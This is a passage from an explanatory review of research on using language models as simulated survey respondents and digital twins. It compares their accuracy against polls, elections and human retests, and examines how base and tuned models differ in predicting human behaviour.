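Real silicon samples behave in much the same way. Verasight's first report, from 2025, compared simulated answers with a real poll on Trump's approval and the generic ballot. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the national figures by between 4 and 23 points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people did. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, national percentages came within about four points,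 but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that 30-point error must be noise in the human data. If a poll contains only 20 members of a group, chance alone typically moves their percentage by about 11 points.

Noise is a less likely explanation for large groups such as the parties. In the test of THESEUS, the national figures were off by 6.6 points, while those for Democrats were off by 13.8, for Republicans by 11.7 and for independents by 10.4. Going from 500 simulated participants to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, although ten times as many people would cut the sampling error of an ordinary poll by about two thirds. A margin of error calculated in the usual way from 5,000 simulated answers would be small, but it would not measure how far those answers are from real people's.

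### Exaggerated groups and flattened ones

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) conclude that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

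A single mechanism could produce both faults, making the public look too divided on some questions and too united on others. Suppose every simulated member of a group gives that group's most common answer. When that answer differs between groups, as on abortion, the groups move far apart, like sample A in the table. When it is the same in every group, the sample becomes almost unanimous. The computer scientist Ben Recht, discussing this literature in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), describes the underlying fault as a lack of diversity inside the made-up categories. In his example, all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog answer alike.

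Verasight found instead that models made the differences between groups too small. THESEUS pulled every party towards an even split, as in sample B, and a silicon sample that Verasight built for the 2026 elections also understated group differences. It is therefore not safe to generalise that models exaggerate these differences, even across studies published within two months of each other.

Some of the conflict between the studies may come from how they turn a model's output into answers. When each simulated participant gives only its most likely answer, minority answers within a group disappear, as with the strong Democrats described earlier. Averaging the model's probabilities keeps those answers, but a model that is too cautious may then put a group at 60% when the true figure is 80%. Verasight collected probabilities for the elections. But the studies also differ in their questions and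 in what the prompts revealed about each person, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

To correct a model's survey answers, a researcher needs to know whether the model exaggerates or flattens the differences between groups. If it flattens them, a researcher who assumed exaggeration and moved each group's answers towards the national average would make the error worse.

### Fourteen Senate races

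All these comparisons treat a human survey as the truth, although surveys have errors too. Recht asks which to believe when Pew's human and simulated samples disagree, since the human answers come from an online panel. An election offers a more reliable standard because officials count the votes. If the researcher records the forecast before the result exists, the model also cannot have memorised the result.

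Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive elections to the US Senate in November 2026 and published it as *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The company sells surveys of human respondents, so it has an interest in the answer. It also built the silicon sample itself:

1. It started from a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of characteristics, and adjusted the table to match the result of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification.
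2. From this table it drew 1,000 personas for each state.
3. It had GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, give the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.
4. It froze the resulting forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them, and the polling averages from the same day, with preliminary returns.

The next table shows errors in the margin between the two main parties, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

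| | Silicon sample | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error without that lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is not in Verasight's summary. It can be calculated from the first two because the squared typical error equals the squared lean plus the squared remainder. It shows that the silicon sample did worse than the polls mostly because of its lean. The sample may have been nearly as good as the polls at ranking the states from most Republican to most Democratic.

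Both methods leaned towards the Republicans, partly perhaps because voters moved towards the Democrats late in the campaign, which no forecast from early October could include. That would not explain why the silicon sample leaned about two points further. The adjustment to the 2024 result, a good one for Republicans, may explain the difference if the model did not know enough about how opinion had shifted since.

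Fourteen races is a small sample, and their errors are not independent, because a national swing affects all of them. A difference of one correctly called winner is meaningless, and the difference between 8.3 and 6.4 points could well have been smaller or larger in another year. The result does rule out the strong claim that this particular method could have replaced the polls. Verasight considers elections a best case for simulation, which is reasonable given how much people write about them and how well party predicts a vote.

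It is harder to say how much GPT-6 Sol itself contributed. The personas already included a good deal of information about each state, and a simple forecast from the 2024 result might have come fairly close without any language model. Recht similarly points out that forecasters have long predicted elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating, without speaking to voters. If a silicon sample beat the polls, that would show it can forecast elections, but one could still doubt whether it measures what people think.

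Verasight compared the simulated voters' answers, group by group, with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but were too small. The largest errors concerned young voters, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. The persona prompt practically contains the answer for a committed Republican, but it contains very little about how a 22-year-old independent who didn't vote in the last election would answer. Voters like her are among those a pollster most needs to ask, because they have no previous vote to look up.

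Companies that sell simulated respondents report better results. CMOtech UK, a marketing trade site, describes a study of one such system, sold by Electric Twin. Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist who worked on the tests, said that the simulated answers fell within the same range as real people's on most questions, and that simulated respondents don't tire or forget. Comparing a simulation with the range of several human samples is fair, since human panels also disagree with one another. But that result doesn't show how large the errors were on the other questions, and a buyer can't tell in advance which questions those will be. The study recommends using simulated audiences for exploratory work before a larger human survey.

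## Predicting the answers of individual people

Wrong answers from simulated participants can cancel out in survey totals, but not when each digital twin is compared with the one person it represents. Suppose again that 50% of people choose option A, 30% B and 20% C. A silicon sample with these shares, but with the answers assigned at random, would match only 38% of individuals (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while answering A for everyone would match 50%.

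Raw accuracy therefore means little by itself. A useful twin has to beat the rule that gives everyone the most common answer, which needs neither personal data nor a language model. As an upper benchmark, researchers use people's own consistency when they retake the survey, but a twin can exceed it. Suppose a respondent says "agree" four times out of five and "disagree" otherwise, independently each time. She repeats her previous answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts "agree" for her is right 80% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by her consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 118%.

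### Two-hour interviews with 1,000 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results so far. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team removed 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already. A model then read each person's transcript and answered the remaining questions as that person would.

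*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in the original version of the study, twins based on interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 85% on the survey, compared with about 70% for twins based only on demographic facts. A revised version repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model, and adds several baselines. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first column of figures.

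| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress from most common answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
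| Decision trees (no language model) | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A normalised accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75%. By the stricter measure in the last column, the model got halfway to matching people's own consistency when given the interviews. It still did much better than with demographic facts, which barely helped it predict how individuals differed.

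The decision trees, a standard statistical method, did as well as the best twins, but they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. Training an open language model on both such answers and the interviews raised accuracy further, to 75.2%. A researcher with a new question has no such answers to train on, but a twin can still respond to it.

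Much of the interview was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet points reduced it to 68.7%, so the model relied mainly on the facts and hardly at all on how people spoke. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Twins should therefore be less accurate on subjects that the interview did not cover.

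More personal detail did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins' choices were closer than people's to the ones that maximise earnings, and more personal detail did not correct this.

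Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies for existing twins

The largest independent test was less encouraging. It used the public dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and money. Twins based on these data had reached a normalised accuracy of 88% in a first test, but that test relied on well-known experiments and did not compare the twins with simpler personas.

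In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share misinformation to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. The 1,784 people who took part and their twins, run on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* contains the news release for the study's publication in *Science Advances*. The study is almost certainly the one Science News covered in September 2026 in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

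Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin's answer that is off by one point scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
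|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The rich personal data did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographic facts did. The personal data improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²). The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the same model gave without any personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people the twins represented (0.252).

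### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

Suppose four people answer 5, 6, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins answer 6, 6, 5 and 5. Two twins are exactly right and two miss by one point, so the accuracy is 0.92. But the correlation is zero, because a twin's answer doesn't help predict whether its person chose 5 or 6. A model can get high accuracy by predicting roughly where people's answers lie, without using any information about the individual. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, always predicting the midpoint would give an accuracy of 0.75.

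The correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. That ranking could help a company decide which customers to approach first, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs each person's actual rating.

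The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, for one question at a time. They note that Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations by calculating them across questions, for one person at a time. A model can do well on that second measure by predicting which questions most people answer with high numbers. This may explain why, in the interview study's personality results, twins with only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 but had the same average error as giving everyone the sample's mean scores.

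### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the weak result in the 19 studies comes from the questions rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 participants' answers to each target question. The average correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29, so the personal data apparently contained little information about these outcomes. The twins saw none of the target answers, but their correlation matched that of the statistical model trained on about 180 people. Their accuracy matched only that of the model trained on about 75 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's answers also reduces the correlation.

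The attitude questions in the General Social Survey are probably easier to predict. They resemble the survey questions whose answers some of the twins were given, and many concern parts of life that the interviews covered, whereas the new studies often involved unfamiliar tasks. In the interview study, personal data also stopped helping when the predictions moved from attitudes to behaviour in the economic games.

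The choice of model could also explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks with Claude Opus 5.5 and found the reverse. The answers of twins given interviews and survey answers matched their own person's on 73% of questions, and matched those of a version without personal information on 64%. Peng and colleagues had tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none beat GPT-4.1, whose best setting gave a correlation of 0.232. Running the newest models on the same 164 outcomes would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

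Some of the twins' answers also seem to come from published research instead of the person's data. In a classic experiment, the twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with the option already selected, but they did not show it in a new experiment on the same effect.

### Predicting a change of mind

A twin may predict what someone thinks now but not how that person would respond to a new situation or argument. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test that used interviews with 54 people and questions on public surveillance, healthcare and housing. The best model inferred 78% of current beliefs correctly but only 69% of answers about new situations, while people repeated 86% of their own answers after two weeks. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether an opinion would change. When it predicted a change, it was right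 about the direction 89% of the time.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied belief changes in 391 participants in Britain. Each person rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Everyone did this for three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models then simulated each participant from a description of the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

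In the main test, the models also received the person's real starting opinion. The table compares the final opinions the models predicted with the real ones, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
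| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's answers leaned significantly in one direction after the correction for testing six models. For the other five, this is a modest success, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average difference (first column). GPT-5 Mini, for example, has the smallest average difference but the second-largest error. Some models' errors also went in opposite directions on different topics and cancelled out only in the total.

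The natural baseline for the second column is a prediction that nobody changes their mind. Its error would equal the average size of the changes people made. A model's predictions improve on the starting opinion only if their error is smaller than that.

When the models had to generate the starting opinions from the personal descriptions, all six produced too few strong opinions, and the final opinions they derived from these were significantly biased. The descriptions also contributed little in the main test. Pohl and colleagues removed demographics, personality or both for three of the models, and accuracy showed no consistent change. These traits barely predicted how people's own opinions changed, so they could do little to improve a model's predictions.

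Even when the models started from real opinions, their answers changed differently from people's. The models mostly overused the neutral position. Their answers also changed more often than people's did, but usually by a single point, whereas people sometimes changed their opinion a lot.

The models also failed to predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the model's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed a good deal about the comments, so their rankings may have been hard for anyone to predict. But the models ranked the comments in much the same way whichever person they were simulating.

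Simulation accuracy showed no general trend up or down across successive training stages of Olmo 3, so preference tuning may not explain the neutral answers.

These errors are a particular problem for simulations of social media, in which models exchange messages and revise their opinions over many rounds. Even if the researcher starts with real opinions, the second round begins with simulated ones, so errors are likely to build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift", though they tested only a single round.

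### Filling in missing answers

Researchers can also use a model to complete a questionnaire that someone has partly answered. The model then has that person's real answers to closely related questions, which should make the task easier. But a simple program may also be able to do it, because a person tends to give similar answers to similar questions.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested this in October 2026 on two surveys, one of 500 people about automated cars and one of 426 people about light electric vehicles. They hid part of each person's answers and had Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small predict them. They compared these models with a program that turned each known answer into a sentence, such as one stating that the person strongly agrees that automated cars are useful. The program then wrote a similar sentence for each possible answer to the missing question and chose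 the one closest in meaning to a sentence from a known answer. It measured closeness with software that represents the meaning of sentences as lists of numbers.

On automated cars, all three language models beat this program whether they were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. On light electric vehicles, their advantage was much smaller. With 20% of the answers, or about four per person, none was significantly better than the program. Gemini 3.7 Flash was significantly better with 50% and 80%, Luna only with 50%, and Mistral with neither.

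The data on automated cars are public and the subject is widely studied, so the models may have seen the survey or similar ones during training. The data on light electric vehicles are not public, so with few answers to work from, the models may have relied on little more than the similarity between questions. Two surveys are not enough to establish this explanation.

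## The same model compared before and after tuning

A tuned model that answers unlike people may have been a poor simulator of them before tuning. To find out, researchers give the same test to the base and tuned versions of a model. The two versions share an architecture, a size and nearly everything they learned in pretraining, so any difference between their answers must come from the later training or from how the researcher put the questions. Comparing GPT-4 with Claude can't narrow down the cause that far. Comparing base and tuned versions requires open models, because the companies behind the strongest systems don't release the base versions.

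The later training has several stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. For the chat version, a GPT model rather than a person judged some of the preference pairs.

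A tuned model has also learned a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. Some base models have also been trained on more than raw text. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) describes how the Olmo 3 base model went through a "mid-training" stage with a good deal of reasoning data. Comparing the base model with its tuned version can't show the effect of this stage, because both models went through it.

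### Predicting moves in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and they get nothing if they never agree. In persuasion, a seller describes a product, truthfully or not, in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to buy. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer exchange prices, and either can leave to deal with someone else. The last kind consists of two matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoffs, and people played these for ten rounds. One is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.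 In the other, the battle of the sexes, the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones.

Shapira and colleagues had the models predict people's decisions in these games rather than play them. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the game so far, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions. If a model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest on other words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. They then correlated these predictions with what people had done. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

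| Task | Human data | Wins for the base model | Wins for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **10,050 decisions** | **213** | **22** |
| Matrix games played once | about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
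| Choices between two lotteries | 1,001 problems | 28 | 62 |

In the main comparison, base models read plain text and tuned models read their own chat format. This difference seems to account for some of the base models' lead, which fell from 9.7:1 to 5.0:1 when both read plain text, and to 5.3:1 when both read the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. Other changes to the prompt had little effect. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers tried ten versions, including one that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided and others that described the player as selfish, emotional or fair-minded. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

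A model could win these comparisons without predicting people well. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, no model's correlation with human decisions reached 0.5, and the tuned models were often useless as predictors. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 and the tuned version −0.27, so the tuned version tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

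The pattern reversed for decisions that people made only once. Tuned models won 4.1 to 1 on one-shot matrix games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining lead is too large to be explained by chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

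### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning gives a model a normative bias. Human raters reward answers that are fair, cooperative and socially appropriate, so a tuned model learns to predict the behaviour people approve of. Real players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and they have more opportunities to do so as a game goes on. The researchers point out that tuning can't simply have damaged the models, because the tuned models did better than the untuned ones on one-shot games and lotteries.

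The paper's most direct evidence uses the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution of a game, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with this equilibrium. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions.

But people often don't approve of the textbook solution. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that solution is to defect, which few raters would call fair or cooperative. The result therefore shows that tuned models lean towards the solutions game theory prescribes, but it is little evidence of whether they lean towards behaviour people approve of. These two meanings of "normative" differ in the very games where the paper's argument requires them to agree.

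The change after round one could also have a simpler explanation. From the second round on, the prompt contains earlier moves, often including the player's own. A base model is trained to continue documents in keeping with how they began, so it may be better at predicting that a player who has refused two decent offers will probably refuse a third. Tuning could weaken that ability without teaching the model anything about norms. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among their open questions. They tried a prompt that left out the dialogue, but too few models gave usable answers.

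### How much the count of wins proves

The paper gives odds of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ that base models would win so often by chance. That calculation treats 235 comparisons as independent coin tosses, but they aren't independent, because 32 of the 120 pairs come from the Qwen family and every model in a game was tested on the same human decisions. Some tuned models also appear in two pairs. Three Code Llama Instruct models are each paired with both an ordinary Code Llama model and a version specialised in Python, although an Instruct model can't have been made from both.

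A more cautious count treats each model family as a single result. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, with scores ranging from 17–0 in Llama to 5–3 in SmolLM. They would win all seven by chance once in 128 tries. This count still favours base models, but the evidence is much weaker than when each comparison is counted separately.

The researchers also dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed decisions, or if both had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. Base models won 380 to 100 without these filters, and won a larger share with them.

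Because correlation ignores scale, it also can't show whether the predicted rates are right. Suppose two people accept an offer and two refuse, and a model gives their chances of accepting as 12%, 11%, 2% and 1%. The correlation is 0.995, but the average predicted acceptance rate is 6.5% and the actual rate is 50%. A base model with a higher correlation than its tuned version could still produce a silicon sample with the wrong acceptance rate.

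Finally, all the people were playing against language models, so the offers and arguments they responded to were machine-generated. In the first three games they saw only a name for their opponent, such as "Alice", and in the matrix games they knew that the opponent might be artificial. It is unknown whether base models would have the same lead on games between two people.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

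Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after tuning on SIMBENCH and found that the effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. They grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score. On a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24.

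The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942. It is this strong partly because it was calculated from averages over groups of questions. For single questions, a regression on entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance from the human answers.

Part of the pattern also comes from how the error is calculated. Suppose one model always answers 50/50 and another always gives 85% to the more popular option. If people split 95 to 5, the first model is off by 0.45 and the second by 0.10. If people split 60 to 40, the first is off by 0.10 and the second by 0.25. The second model does worse on the more divisive question, even though it identifies the majority view on both questions and the first model identifies it on neither. A base model may therefore do better on a divisive question only because its prediction is closer to 50/50.

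To separate the ways in which tuning changes the score, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate quantity and a part that does not. The intermediate quantity here was the entropy of the model's own answers:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of tuning on entropy × effect of entropy on the score)

Tuning lowered the models' entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with 15.6 more points. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an estimated loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers. Tuning also had a direct effect of +6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues attribute the direct gain to better instruction-following.

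A serious weakness of this estimate is that only the tuned models stated percentages, so the direct effect includes any benefit of that method. Without it, many of the tuned models would have scored below their base versions. The estimate also applies one average slope to all questions, though narrower answers should help where people agree and hurt where they disagree.

The effect of tuning depended on the size of the model. Tuning lowered the score in all five pairs with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it in seven of the eight larger ones. Qwen2.5's score fell from 8.8 to −12.0 at 3 billion parameters and rose from 13.3 to 27.6 at 72 billion. This may be because small models are bad at writing out sensible percentages. In the repeated games, where Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both models, size had the opposite effect. The base model's typical lead in bargaining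 grew from 0.22 in models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 in those with at least 14 billion.

### Opinion polls and whole experimental sessions

In opinion surveys, too, the comparison between base and tuned models seems to depend on how researchers get the distribution of answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) predicted the answers of 22 American groups from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters. Shapira and colleagues report that this study found tuned models "dramatically worse" than base models when the prompt contained no examples. This fits the SIMBENCH finding that tuned models do badly when measured by token probabilities, but it doesn't show that they know less about public opinion.

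The models in that test matched human answers poorly in any case. With the best of three ways of describing the group, those in the main comparison were 0.138 to 0.173 away from the human answers on the Pew questions, measured by Wasserstein distance. A uniform guess was 0.178 away, and a fresh sample of human respondents was 0.031 away.

The broadest comparison that treats both models alike is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains the sessions of 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, written out trial by trial with the instructions and every response. They measured how much probability a model gave to each response a person actually made:

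loss = −ln(probability of the person's response), averaged over responses.

A model that gave the response a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 40% has a loss of 0.92. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low.

Base models had lower losses in almost every pair from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and on average in every domain from economic games to memory. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models (which here include preference-tuned ones) and 0.14 for reasoning models. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. This test used no chat format, and adding one made the tuned models worse.

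Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If tuning only raised the probability of the answer a model already considered most likely, that answer would match people's choices as often as before. In the experiments with discrete choices, the tuned models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often, so tuning had also changed which answers were most likely.

The gap between base and tuned models has widened in newer models, at least in the one family that Binz and colleagues followed over time. It was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting human behaviour. A researcher who replaces an old tuned model with a new one may therefore see a smaller improvement than the base models made.

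### One training stage at a time

Researchers can also test model families other than Olmo 3 stage by stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names earlier OLMo models, Instella and versions of Llama 3.1. The OLMo 2 models went through the same three stages as Olmo 3, according to their technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Hu and colleagues scored the OLMo 2 models on SIMBENCH at every stage but did not discuss the stages separately.

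| OLMo 2 model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference optimisation | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score at all three sizes, but the switch to stated percentages happened at the same step. The later columns all use stated percentages, so they can be compared directly. Preference optimisation raised the score by 30 points in the middle model and 8.5 in the largest, and lowered it by 8 in the smallest. The 30-point gain probably came more from the model learning to write sensible percentages than from it learning about people. Still, the largest model scored best straight after preference optimisation, which suggests that preference tuning is not the main cause of worse simulation.

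Other work on successive tuning stages also finds that much of the change comes early. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how far models converge on the same one-word answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one among 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, and the later stages added little. Some of that rise came from the base model learning to answer at all, and greater agreement with other models doesn't show that a model agrees less with people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, found no systematic change from preference optimisation or reinforcement learning in Olmo 3. Pohl and colleagues saw no steady trend across Olmo 3's stages when they simulated changes of opinion.

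A sequence of checkpoints still can't completely isolate the effect of one stage, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. For example, preference optimisation might do little only because instruction tuning has already narrowed the answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a better design, comparing instruction tuning alone with instruction tuning followed by preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. The Olmo 3 developers also released models that went straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning, which would show what reinforcement learning does without the other stages.

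### Do cognitive biases come from pretraining?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of instruction data. They repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements of training, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, while models with the same base should if the biases come from pretraining.

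The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly a set divides into groups, dividing the models by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that tuning mostly brings them out.

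A score of 0.104 is better than chance, but the groups still overlap heavily. Each comparison also had only two base models, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text. More importantly for simulation, the experiment compares one set of instruction data with another, so it doesn't show that tuning itself has little effect. The scores for the original models suggest that it has a large one. Positive scores in the table mean a bias in the human direction.

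| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| The same with invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Almost all the base models score near zero, and all the tuned ones score further from it, in a direction that depends on the model. Tuning can therefore give a model a human bias that its base version did not show, or the opposite bias. The experiment did not include preference tuning, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would strengthen or remove these biases.

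### When tuning helps

As a rule of thumb, tuning in these studies helps a model reproduce human behaviour when people agree with one another, and also when they behave as textbook theory predicts. The table compares these two rules, and two features of the tests, with the main results.

| Test | Earlier choices in the prompt | How the tuned model answered | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, from round two | Yes | Token probabilities | Base |
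| Repeated games, round one | No | Token probabilities | Tuned, clearly only in bargaining |
| One-shot games and lotteries | No | Token probabilities | Tuned |
| Psych-201 sessions | Yes | Token probabilities | Base, by a little |
| Opinions of American groups | No | Token probabilities | Base |
| SIMBENCH, people agree | No | Stated percentages | Tuned |
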